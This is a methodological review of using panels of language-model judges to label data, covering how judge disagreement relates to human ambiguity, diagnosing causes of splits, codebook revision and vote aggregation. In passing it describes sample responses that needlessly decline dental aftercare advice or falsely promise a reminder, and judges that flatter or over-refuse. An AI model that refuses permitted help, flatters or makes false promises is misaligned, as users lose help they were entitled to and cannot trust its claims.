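Kohli's panel of nine judges gives much less support to the inference that disagreement between judges marks ambiguous items. On 1,000 MNLI items, the rank correlation between the entropy of the panel's votes and the entropy of each item's 100 human labels was 0.301. Sorting the items by how much the panel disagrees would therefore only loosely match sorting them by how much people disagree.

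The judges' votes were better at predicting whether the panel's majority label matched the human majority. The two labels matched on 90.9% of the items where the judges were unanimous and 63.1% of the others. Kohli also gives accuracy for each level of entropy, which shows how it changes with the size of the split.

| Split among nine judges | Items | Majority label correct |
|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 91% |
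| 8–1 | 178 | 79% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 63% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 65% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 47% |
| Votes for all three labels | 107 | 55% |

(The last row leaves out four items with three votes for each label.) One dissenting vote lowers accuracy by 12 points, while 7–2 and 6–3 splits are about equally reliable. Disagreement is useful for deciding which labels to recheck, but it is weaker evidence of ambiguity, since a panel can be wrong about an item that is clear to people.

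The unanimous votes are the bigger problem. At least 80% of the human annotators chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 items, yet the judges were unanimous on 319. So at least 140 of the unanimous votes, or 44%, were on items where more than a fifth of the annotators chose a label other than the most popular one. The number is higher unless the judges were unanimous on all 179.

Kohli also measured how far the panel's vote shares were from the human ones, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance averaged 0.19 for the third of items with the least human disagreement and 0.35 for the third with the most. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because nine votes represent a divided population less accurately than a united one. But it is also consistent with the judges tending to agree on one label where people split between two or three.

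### Why the two results differ

The contrast may be partly due to the statistics used. Nakamura and colleagues compared the averages of two groups of texts, which can differ clearly even when the groups overlap a lot. A rank correlation is a more demanding test because it depends on the order of every item.

The choice of items probably matters more. The political science texts were random samples, and the three coders agreed on 72% of them, so the study mostly compares clear texts with contested ones. Nie and colleagues chose ChaosNLI's MNLI items because annotators had disagreed on them, so even the third of Kohli's sample with the least human disagreement includes many items that divide people. The judges therefore had to separate contested items from more contested ones, and a signal that finds the ambiguous minority in an ordinary dataset can easily fail at that.

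The instructions differed too. In the political science tasks, people and models worked from the same detailed codebook. Kohli prompted the judges to answer with one word, "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction", without defining the terms. A judge then has to rely on what it learned about these terms in training, and models have seen many examples from public inference datasets. If the judges all learned the same convention for borderline cases, they would agree where people don't.

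The make-up of the panels may also have contributed. Nakamura and colleagues mixed small models from 2024 with some of the best available in spring 2026, and models of such uneven ability can disagree more on hard texts. Kohli's judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, and made many of the same errors. Imprecise measurement of human disagreement cannot explain Kohli's weaker result, since 100 annotators measure it far better than three coders do. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

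The political science tasks are the closer comparison for a team labelling a fresh random sample under a written codebook, while ChaosNLI is closer for a team that has already filtered its data down to hard cases.

### One judge's probabilities and repeated runs

A single judge can also indicate uncertainty, which would be cheaper than running a panel. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, prompted GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to give a probability for each category instead of choosing one. They mainly wanted better statistical estimates from a small number of human labels, but two of their datasets have several human labels per text, so they could also check whether a model's uncertainty matches human disagreement.

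In one of these datasets, five people had classified each of 3,575 news sentences as factual, mixed or the writer's opinion. When a model labelled a sentence "factual" or "opinion", a higher stated probability generally went with a larger share of people choosing the same label. There was no such trend for "mixed", the category where a team would expect the most borderline cases.

The full set of probabilities was also closer to the human vote shares than the model's top label alone, for all three models on both datasets. This is easy to achieve when people are divided, because a top label counts as 100% for one category, and almost any prediction that spreads probability across categories will be closer to their votes.

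In the second dataset, 2,974 online comments labelled for hate speech, Luna gave one category a probability of at least 0.95 on 88% of the comments, Qwen3-32B on 52% and Sonnet 5 on only 6%. A team that reviewed every comment whose top probability was below 0.95 would read 12% of the data with Luna and 94% with Sonnet 5. The probabilities are more useful for ranking items within one model than for applying a fixed threshold, but even the ranking is unreliable. On the news sentences, agreement among people rose with the confidence of Luna and Sonnet 5 but not steadily with that of Qwen3-32B. On the comments, people agreed most where the models were most confident, but there was no consistent pattern at lower confidence. Wang and Li note that they can't tell from their data why people disagreed.

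Running one model repeatedly is another easy way to look for ambiguous items. Nakamura and colleagues ran seven open models ten times on each text at a temperature of 1.0 and recorded whether the label ever changed.

| Model | Label changed, people agreed | Label changed, people split |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 11.9% | 15.0% |
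| Gemma 3 12B | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 1.9% |

Only the first three differences are statistically significant. Most of the other models almost never changed their labels between runs, so running one of them repeatedly would miss nearly all of the contested texts. Getting the same label from one model every time may not mean that the text is unambiguous.

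Nakamura and colleagues tested six surface features of the texts, including length, rare words, hedging and negation. People disagreed somewhat more about longer texts, but none of the features significantly predicted disagreement between models. The researchers suggest that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to the boundaries of a particular category, which general features of language don't capture.

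### Verdicts under reworded policies

A team can also reword the codebook and see which labels change. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, did this with judges that read logs of AI agents at work and labelled the agents' behaviour safe or unsafe under a written policy. Some rewordings only changed the sentence structure, swapped in synonyms or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each of these kept the original meaning. In a separate test, the judges received strict and lenient versions of the policy, which covered the same risks but set different thresholds.

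The logs came from a dataset with two human labels per item, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called an item clear if the two labels matched and ambiguous if they differed. The table shows how often each judge's verdict changed. For the equivalent rewordings, the figures leave out the changes expected from rerunning the same prompt.

| Judge | Equivalent rewording: clear / ambiguous items | Strict to lenient policy: clear / ambiguous items |
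|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% / 3.8% | 58.7% / 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% / 4.0% | 31.3% / 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% / 3.3% | 68.0% / 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% / 25.9% | 30.0% / 50.0% |

Gemini's figures for equivalent rewordings are high because they count unreadable answers as changes. Without those, its rate on clear items is about 6.5%.

Equivalent rewordings changed verdicts on clear items almost as often as on ambiguous ones, so a changed verdict is a poor sign of ambiguity. The changes also rarely overlapped between judges. For every pair of judges, less than 20% of the items whose verdict changed for at least one judge changed for both. If ambiguity in the items caused the changes, several judges should have changed their verdicts on the same items.

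In one log, an agent republishes material from a public health website, and both human labels are "safe". DeepSeek-V3.2 also called it safe in three identical runs, but switched to "unsafe" when the policy was reworded with synonyms, citing a copyright notice on the source. A reader might find the copyright question debatable, so two matching human labels are weak evidence that an item is clear.

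Moving from the strict to the lenient policy changed a larger share of verdicts on ambiguous items, but it also changed many verdicts on clear items, where the human label had stayed the same. Only about 10% of items in the full dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, ambiguous items would make up 11% to 16% of the items whose verdict changed, depending on the judge. Reviewing the changed items would therefore be little better than reviewing a random sample for finding ambiguous ones.

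These results seem to conflict with those of Nakamura and colleagues, who tried 64 prompts and found that the changes in verdict clustered on contested texts. The likely reason is that many of their prompts left out definitions or rules. A judge then has to supply its own, which makes little difference on an obvious case and a lot on a borderline one. The equivalent rewordings left out none of this information, so the changes in verdict had more to do with the judge than with the item.

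This kind of false alarm may become rarer. Weng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger and more capable judge, and it changed its verdict no more often when they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning than when they repeated the same prompt.

### What each kind of vote justifies

A split vote is reason to have a person read the item, but not enough to record it as ambiguous, because nearly half of the disagreement in the political science tasks fell on texts where three people had agreed. A lone dissent is weak evidence of ambiguity when it comes from a judge that often dissents on easy items, and Nakamura and colleagues recommend dropping models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other. A split is stronger evidence if it persists when the judges run again and has capable judges on both sides. Even then, an unclear codebook could be the cause.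 In the one task where the team tested a clearer codebook, agreement rose among both people and capable models.

A unanimous vote justifies more trust in the label, as the gap between 90.9% and 63.1% in Kohli's data shows. But it doesn't prove that the item is clear, because each judge reports only the label it thinks best. Suppose 70% of people would choose one label for an item and 30% another. Five independent judges who each voted like a randomly chosen person would still be unanimous on 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 17% of such items. If the judges' errors overlapped so much that they voted as two blocs, this would rise to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. If every judge picked the more popular label, they would always be unanimous.

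Better judges could therefore make disagreement a worse sign of ambiguity. If every judge always chose the label that most people would choose, the panel would split only on items that divide people almost evenly. It would be unanimous on the rest, whether people were divided 55–45 or 100–0.

A team has to check some of the items its judges agreed on to learn how many ambiguous ones it is missing. The approach that takes the least work is to add a random sample of these unanimous items to the ones that people review. The bounds that Nakamura and colleagues propose for later statistics include the same safeguard. They use disagreement between models as a stand-in for ambiguity and correct it with a random sample that people have checked.

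## Finding the cause of a disagreement

The right response to a split vote depends on why the judges split. If some judges have a fact wrong, someone should look it up. If the codebook never defined "harmful", someone should define it, and more votes won't help. The wrong remedy can do damage, as when a team rewrites a clear rule because one weak judge couldn't follow it.

| Vote pattern | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
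|---|---|---|---|
| One judge's vote changes between runs or when the answers swap places | Noise or position bias | Repeat the call in both orders | Reduce that judge's runs to one vote or record none; replace the judge if this happens often |
| The same judge dissents on many items, usually in the same direction | A different threshold, or a weak judge | Compare how often each judge uses each label, then check some of the dissents against the codebook | Drop the judge if it is wrong; spell out the threshold if it is right |
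| The same judges take the same sides on many items, and each side favours a different quality | Different priorities | Ask about each quality separately | State the priorities in the codebook, or keep a soft label |
| Judges draw different conclusions from the same rule, or rely on rules that conflict | An unclear codebook | Reword the rule and rerun the judges on these items and on new ones | Revise the codebook and relabel |
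| Judges choose "unclear" or assume different things about the situation | Missing information | Add the context and rerun the judges | Supply the context for all such items, or mark them as undecidable |
| Judges make contradictory claims about a fact | Some judges are wrong | Look it up, calculate it or run the code | Follow the evidence, even against the majority |

One item can fit several rows of the table. The judges' written reasons can suggest a cause, and most of the tests then change something to see whether the disagreement disappears. It makes sense to start with the checks on individual judges that take little effort. Tests for factual disagreement should come before tests for different priorities, because a judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will probably prefer it too.

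### Unstable judges and constant dissenters

Repeating each comparison with the responses in both orders reveals unstable judges. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 judges to compare pairs of responses on individual qualities. The two smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-2B, chose whichever response came second about 80% of the time, and the team left both out of its main analysis. Such votes can make a panel disagree even on clear items.

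A judge that constantly disagrees with the others is harder to deal with because it may be right, as Claude Haiku 4.5 may have been in the safety study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues. Someone has to read a sample of its dissents alongside the codebook before deciding whether to drop it.

### Different priorities

Judges can agree on how two responses differ and still disagree on which is better. To find out how often this happens, Cao and colleagues had each judge pick an overall winner for each of 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. In separate calls, each judge also judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity, warmth and factual accuracy.

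Among the 19 remaining judges, pairs that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for pairs that chose the same winner.

In one pair, the user asks for the best home workout routine. Response A says it depends on the person and recommends seeing a doctor and a fitness coach. Response B lists exercises such as squats, deadlifts and chin-ups. Eleven judges preferred B and eight preferred A. Yet all 19 found B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently about insightfulness found A more insightful.

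To estimate each judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues predicted its overall choices from its attribute comparisons. A comparison *d* is 1 if the judge found more of the attribute in A, −1 if it found more in B, and 0 if it gave no consistent answer. The prediction is a logistic regression:

probability of choosing A = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Here σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, *b* is a constant, and each weight *w* measures how strongly an attribute counts towards winning. Suppose only insightfulness and specificity mattered in the workout example, so the first *d* is 1 and the second is −1. A judge with weights of 1.0 for insightfulness and 0.4 for specificity would choose A with probability σ(0.6) ≈ 0.65. With the weights swapped, the probability would be σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.35.

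Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.91 between two halves of the data, but the average correlation between judges' weights was only 0.61. Simulated judges with identical priorities reached 0.94, so estimation noise explains little of the difference between the real judges. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

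The 85.9% agreement is mostly about obvious differences, because it covers only comparisons on which each judge gave the same definite answer in both orders. These are about 22% of the comparisons on pairs where the two judges chose different winners. With a single order, agreement falls to 69.5%. If "no clear difference" counts as an answer, the judges agreed less about attributes (average kappa 0.425) than about winners (0.491).

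Some apparent differences in priorities may also be noise. Two judges still chose different winners 14.5% of the time when they agreed on every attribute that both could settle and there were at least 20 such attributes. Cao and colleagues collected each overall choice only once, in one order, so a second run might have reversed some of them.

Judges also differ in what they notice. When the team replaced a judge's attribute comparisons with those of Qwen3.5-27B, the accuracy of the predicted choices fell from 82.2% to 73.9%. Replacing the judge's weights lowered it only to 79.9%. The two replacements are not equally large changes, so the results don't establish which cause matters more, but they are a reason not to assume that every disagreement comes from different priorities.

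Cao and colleagues also had seven people judge 23 pairs, including 21 on which the models had disagreed. On those 21, two people chose the same winner 57.6% of the time but agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons. This shows that people, like the models, can agree on attributes and still disagree on the winner. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the team had selected the pairs and asked about only two or three attributes for each.

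A panel that agrees with people about attributes may still predict their preferences poorly. In the human study, the models' majority matched the human majority on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but it picked the same winner in only 13 of the 22 cases where a majority of people agreed on one. In the workout example, six of the seven people preferred the list of exercises.

A team can test whether judges have different priorities using far fewer than 87 attributes. It can ask each judge to assess the pairs they disagreed on for only the few qualities named in the codebook, then check whether the answers agree. If they do, the team should specify in the codebook which quality takes precedence.

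Listing the attributes to consider may not be enough, because each judge still weighs them in its own way. When Cao and colleagues gave four judges six attributes for each dataset, agreement with the datasets' own labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Learning weights for the same six attributes from labelled examples worked better for three judges and about equally well for the fourth. With all 87 attributes, learned weights raised average agreement across the 21 judges from 66.5% to 72.0%. In a separate test on three datasets, the gains levelled off after 128 to 256 labels.

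No single set of weights suits every dataset, though. Choosing the wordier response matches 79% of the labels in one of the 17 datasets and 27% in another. If the people who wrote a codebook have no view on whether detail matters more than brevity, both votes are defensible, and a soft label records the split accurately.

### Facts behind a preference

When two of the 19 judges in JudgeProfile chose different winners, they agreed much less about correctness than about style. They agreed on which response was wordier in 96.2% of these comparisons, but on which was more factually accurate in only 64.3%. Agreement on the correctness of the final answer was 66.4%, compared with 91.4% over all pairs. Many judges that choose different winners therefore seem to disagree about which answer is right, although a judge may also overrate the accuracy of the answer it prefers.

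Such a dispute can look like a difference in taste, such as whether to prefer caution or specificity. In another of the 23 pairs, a user asks how to take care of themselves after a tooth extraction. Response A recommends flossing and not letting the mouth get too dry. Response B declines to give specific medical advice and suggests seeing a doctor or nurse. Of the 21 judges, 13 preferred B and eight preferred A. A dentist could say whether A's advice is sound, and if it isn't, being specific makes the response worse.

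Once someone has checked the fact, the team can add it to the item and run the judges again, or record the label directly if the fact settles it. Shu's experiments with programming tasks, which replaced one judge's vote with test results, suggest that using a checked fact can help more than adding another model.

### Rules that judges read differently

Judges sometimes disagree even when nobody disputes the facts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec as it then stood. These three judges labelled 5,000 responses from OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The team counted both non-compliant and ambiguous verdicts as flags.

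Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. A difference in threshold explains only part of the disagreement. The figures imply that, of all the responses, Claude flagged about 22.5% that o3 passed, and o3 flagged about 10% that Claude passed. If Claude had simply been stricter, the second figure would be zero. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations of the principles rather than to oversights.

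In one case, a parent who wants to homeschool their children asks for a science curriculum that avoids evolution and climate change but still prepares the children for college. The response gives a detailed outline that leaves out both topics.

The judge o3 rated the response compliant, reasoning that the request was permissible, the outline contained no scientific falsehoods, and the response gently mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. Claude rated it non-compliant because the specification calls for factual accuracy and evidence-based information, and the response deliberately omitted two well-established theories.

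The two judges disagree about whether an omission can break a rule about accuracy. Neither questions the science, so looking up the facts would not help, and more votes would only show which reading is more common among models. The codebook needs a sentence that settles the question, for example that an omission counts as inaccurate only if it makes the rest misleading. The people writing the codebook have to choose the rule, because the opposite one would be just as clear.

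The judges may also have focused on different rules. Liao and colleagues found that judges often apply a rule differently when it is part of a long ruleset. A team could test for this by giving both judges only the accuracy rule. If the judges then agreed, the rule itself would be clear enough, and the team could resolve the disagreement by checking rules one at a time or stating which one takes priority.

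Zhang and colleagues also measured how much 12 models differed in their responses to users' requests. This is disagreement in behaviour, whereas the judges disagreed in their assessments of the same behaviour. The two are related. The judges flagged, by majority vote, all five OpenAI models' responses in 9.7% of the scenarios where those models differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least.

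A clear rule can permit many responses, so varied responses do not prove that a rule is unclear. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested other ways to stay safe and others only refused, but every response passed the compliance check. Models can also respond alike and fail the check, as when they all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good.

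OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026, so these cases show how judges can interpret a rule differently, but not which rules are ambiguous in the current text.

### Rewriting the codebook

If coders disagree because a rule is unclear, clarifying the rule should reduce the disagreement. Nakamura and colleagues tested this with internal US government texts from Cold War crises. Coders classified each text as mainly about an adversary's domestic politics and resolve or mainly about military matters. The revised codebook had clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and two sample texts of each kind. It also included a rule for mixed texts, under which a text whose main point is political counts as political even if it mentions military causes.

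Alpha among the three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement with people also rose for most of the recent models, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. It fell for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, possibly because the longer instructions were too complex for them. So if a revision increases disagreement on a panel, the team should check which judges are responsible before restoring the old wording.

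The experiment covers one task, and the same three people labelled the same 100 texts twice. One of them had also written the new codebook, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. The crowd workers are a cleaner comparison, because the team randomly assigned each worker to a single task and used the same 20 texts for both versions of the codebook. Nakamura and colleagues report that the clearer version also improved the crowd workers' coding.

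Aroyo and Welty objected that detailed guidelines can force people to agree on labels they don't believe in. That doesn't seem to have happened here. Under the revised codebook, the three coders disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with each other.

The team also revised a codebook for deciding whether a United Nations speech treats climate change as a security issue. The first version listed existential harm and sea-level threats as borderline but gave no rule for labelling them. Under the revised version, such a passage counts only if it clearly treats the damage as a direct threat to security or survival and signals that action is urgent.

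One of the ambiguous texts describes environmental damage in the Maldives as "seriously threatening the very survival of our people". The new rule narrows the question to whether the passage conveys urgency, but people could still disagree about that.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend trying each revision on additional texts and stopping when clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements. Labelling every unclear text "no" would remove the remaining disagreements, but the labels would then measure the intended concept less well.

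### Measuring how ambiguous a rule is

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) found that asking a model to rate how ambiguous each rule is can be a badly misleading way to find unclear rules in advance. The paper's alternative, DELTA, applies each rule to concrete cases and measures how much raters disagree about the outcome.

For each case, a rater answers two questions: does the rule permit this, and does the rule prohibit it? With 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the rater's judgment is

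*x* = (permits + 1 − prohibits) / 2

This equals 1 if the rule only permits the case, 0 if it only prohibits it, and ½ if the rater answers "no" to both questions. For example, the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" doesn't prohibit a student from quizzing herself with AI, but it doesn't expressly permit it either. If x̄ is the average judgment across raters, the disagreement on a case is

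4x̄(1 − x̄)

This is twice the Gini impurity, so it ranges from 0 to 1. The rule's score is the average over all cases.

We can split the disagreement score into doubt within raters and differences between them. Suppose that two of four raters think a rule permits a case and two think it prohibits it. The average is ½ and the disagreement is 1, all of it between raters. If all four think the rule neither permits nor prohibits the case, the disagreement is also 1, but all of it is doubt that the raters share. The first result is a reason to clarify the rule's wording, and the second is a reason to write a rule that covers the case.

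To make the method cheaper, Dong and colleagues used GPT-5 to write cases and descriptions of raters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as those raters. They compared the results with human judgments of 20 university speech policies, with 30 people applying each policy to 20 cases. The rank correlation between simulated and human scores was 0.48. A model's direct ratings of ambiguity were only weakly related to the human scores.

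The adversarial test used policies whose apparent clarity poorly predicted how much people would disagree about them. It was modelled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten policies were meant to produce consensus among the simulated raters and ten to produce disagreement. DELTA ranked the ten consensus policies as the least ambiguous. Direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order, even when the prompt asked the model to imagine scenarios and consider how people with different views might disagree.

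This is good evidence against relying on direct ratings, but weaker evidence for DELTA. The team chose cases and raters to make direct ratings fail, and it doesn't claim that DELTA would pass a test designed to make it fail. The human comparison covers only one subject. Simulated raters with opposing political identities may also disagree because of their values, even if the rule is clear. Still, the basic procedure is easy to borrow. Another team can write a few difficult cases for each rule in its codebook, run the panel on them before the main job, and rewrite the rules that produce disagreement.

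### Missing information

Judges can also disagree because an item leaves out information that determines the better answer. In another pair from Cao and colleagues' human study, a user asks for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. Response A says it has no concept of response time and offers instructions for setting an alarm. Response B promises to send the reminder. The 21 judges preferred B by 11 to 10, and the seven people preferred it by 4 to 3.

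B is the better answer if the assistant can set reminders and a false promise if it can't, but the pair doesn't include that information. The votes don't show what each judge assumed. A team could test whether the missing context caused the split by adding a sentence about the assistant's tools and running the judges again. If the split disappears, it probably did. The added sentence has to be true of the system that produced the responses, because an invented one would change the item being judged.

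Dong and colleagues describe earlier work by Chen and Zhang (2023) that supports matching the remedy to the cause. Chen and Zhang measured each person's uncertainty separately from the differences between people. Adding context where individuals were uncertain and holding discussions where people differed reduced both. Giving every item the same treatment tended to reduce one but worsen the other.

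An "unclear" option can give a first measure of how often a panel's judges lack the information they need, as long as the codebook reserves the option for that purpose. If nobody can supply the missing information, the team should mark the item as undecidable instead of counting the judges' guesses.

### When the form of the question causes the split

Judges may disagree on an item when asked one question but agree when asked another. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset. Their 33 annotators, recruited through a graduate course, scored each response from 1 to 5. They also chose the better response in each pair, or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. Two annotators labelled each pair, and each did both tasks.

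Overall agreement was similar for the two formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons, but the contested items differed. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two answers were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for the same annotator, the preference implied by the scores matched the direct choice in only 60% of cases.

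Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are universally ambiguous and that disagreement depends largely on the format and the annotators, but their data don't fully support this. With only two labels per item, chance strongly affects which items end up three points apart, so the overlap could be low even if some items were always ambiguous. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so annotators could judge different things.

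Disagreement between language models barely overlapped with disagreement between people in this study, with an overlap score below 0.07. In the political science tasks, by contrast, models and people tended to split on the same texts. However, this study used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. For the overlap score, the researchers also inferred preferences from how predictable each response was to a model, not from written verdicts. When they asked the models directly how difficult each item was to judge, the answers did not correlate with human disagreement either.

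When the other checks find nothing, it can still be useful to ask the judges in a second format. If they disagree about which of two answers is better, the team can ask them to assess each answer separately. Agreement on the separate assessments suggests that the comparison caused the disagreement, perhaps because the answers are about equally good. If the judges still disagree, the item or the codebook is the more likely cause.

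## Turning votes into labels

Some votes stay split after a team has checked the facts, supplied missing context and rewritten unclear rules. The dataset still needs an entry for each of those items, which can be one label, a share for each label, or "undecided". A filter for training data needs one label because it has to keep or drop every item, while a dataset meant to show how people differ needs shares. "Undecided" suits items that the codebook leaves open, but using it means the labels cover fewer items.

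A team should decide what its labels will measure before choosing a voting rule, because the same votes can justify very different numbers. Suppose 100 judges split 60 to 40 between A and B. If the team wants to estimate how opinion divides, the estimate for A is 0.6. If it wants to find the one correct label, and each judge is independently right 60% of the time, the probability that A is correct is 0.9997. With more votes in the same proportions, the share stays at 0.6 while the probability moves closer to 1. Many methods for combining votes output a probability of correctness, and a team that stores it as a soft label will make items that divided the judges look nearly unanimous.

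### Majority, unanimity and veto

When judges decide whether to accept an item, every voting rule trades false accepts against false rejects. Suppose five judges each accept 90% of good items and 40% of bad ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 40% |
| Majority: at least three accept | 99% | 32% |
| Minority veto: any two can reject | 92% | 9% |
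| Unanimity: all five accept | 59% | 1% |

Majority voting helps mostly with good items here, because the judges are much better at recognising those. Requiring unanimity blocks nearly all bad items but also rejects two fifths of the good ones. The more the judges share errors, the more similar the results of the voting rules become. If all five judges always voted the same way, every rule would accept 90% of good items and 40% of bad ones.

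A pilot can show how much a majority vote will improve accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted the accuracy of homogeneous juries on two benchmarks. Its predictions were off by a median of 8 and 9 points when they assumed independent errors, but by less than one point when they used the measured error correlation.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested unanimity on SQL database queries. They had 15 open models write queries for 82 requests and chose the six most accurate models as judges. Each judge then assessed whether the 492 queries written by these six models were correct. The reference labels came from running the queries. A query counted as correct only if it gave the same result as a human-written one on ten separate databases.

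Ullah and Serwadda scored each jury by the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of wrong queries it accepted. The best single judge scored just under 0.4. Some judges accepted nearly all correct queries but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. The best juries of two or three scored slightly higher, still accepting nearly all correct queries but somewhat fewer wrong ones. Juries of four or five had low and fairly uniform false-accept rates but rejected more correct queries. The false-accept rates are probably rough, since five of the six models got almost all their queries right, leaving few wrong ones to test.

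The choice of judges mattered at every jury size. Juries that included GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B often did best, and weaker members tended to lower a jury's performance. Results also depended on which model had written the query. GPT-OSS-120B judged CodeLlama 34B's queries very well, scoring above 0.8, while CodeLlama itself scored about zero on them. Ullah and Serwadda tested only unanimity, so their results don't show whether a less strict rule would have kept more correct queries.

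*Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from AICET at the National University of Singapore, compared rules for turning votes into labels. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and all 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. The models recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

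Majority voting cannot correct the errors of judges like these. If 14 judges each caught 25% of invalid items, a majority would object to only 1% of them, even if the judges' errors were independent. A four-judge veto, which rejects an item when at least four judges object, would catch 48%. If each judge wrongly objected to 4% of valid items, the veto would reject only 0.2% of those. In the project's own data, majority voting reduced the largest error in the estimated quality of a model's feedback from 17.6% to 14.8%, while the four-judge veto reduced it to 2.8%. The veto was also more robust to the 9.7% of judge outputs that were missing or malformed. The right threshold depends on the panel, so another team would need labelled items to find its own.

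AICET also used human labels to correct for the judges' bias with a regression. The basic idea can be shown with one judge. If it accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones, and a share *v* of the items is valid, it will accept

0.96*v* + 0.75(1 − *v*)

of all items. An observed acceptance rate of 91.8% therefore implies *v* = 0.80. The correction is delicate because the judge hardly distinguishes the two kinds of item. A change of one point in the observed rate moves the estimate by almost five.

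The regression brought the largest error down to 1.2% using human labels for the output of five models, which took about 200 hours of work. But people had labelled the output of only six models, so there was little left to test it on. The regression also relies on judges making errors at a similar rate on a new model's output, though the results on SQL give some reason to doubt this. It corrects the estimated share of valid items in a dataset but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong.

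Scores need a different rule, usually an average, which one faulty judge can distort. *RoPoLL* counts safety refusals and flattery among such faults and shows that a single corrupted judge can bias ordinary averaging without limit. A fixed scale limits this bias. With five judges scoring from 1 to 5, one judge can move the mean by at most 0.8 points, which is still enough to change many labels. The median is safer because one extreme score can't move it outside the range of the other four.

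### Weighting votes by accuracy

All the rules so far count every judge equally. When the judges differ in accuracy, a minority can be more credible than the majority. Suppose that three judges with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote A, B and B, that their errors are independent, and that A and B are equally likely beforehand. The probability of these votes is

- if A is correct: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
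- if B is correct: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

so the probability that A is correct is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although B has more votes. The same result comes from a weighted vote in which a judge with accuracy *p* has weight ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The first judge's weight is 2.20 and the other two have 0.41 each.

A team can then choose the label according to how harmful each error would be. If accepting a bad item does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the team should accept only items whose probability of being good is above 0.9. It can also set two thresholds and record items that fall between them as undecided.

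The accuracies are usually unknown. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate them from the votes alone in 1979. Their method gives each judge a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the judge gives each label when each label is correct. It can therefore represent a judge that recognises 96% of valid items and only 25% of invalid ones, which a single accuracy figure can't. The method alternates between the labels and the judges:

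1. Start with provisional probabilities for each item's label, such as the vote shares.
2. Treat these as correct and estimate every judge's confusion matrix and the overall frequency of each label.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate each item's probabilities, as in the example above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Judges can be weighted without reference labels because, if their errors are independent, accurate judges agree with the others more often than inaccurate ones do. A judge that guesses at random agrees with the others only at chance level, so it gets almost no weight.

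### How two near-copies take over

The same logic fails when judges agree because they share errors. Suppose judge 1 is right 90% of the time, while judges 2 and 3 always vote alike and are right 60% of the time. Judge 1's errors are independent of theirs, so it agrees with them on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of items. On the other 42%, judge 1 is right six times out of seven.

Dawid–Skene starts from the vote shares, which are two to one for the other two judges' label wherever judge 1 disagrees with them. The table shows a simplified version that gives each judge a single accuracy and assumes the two labels are equally common.

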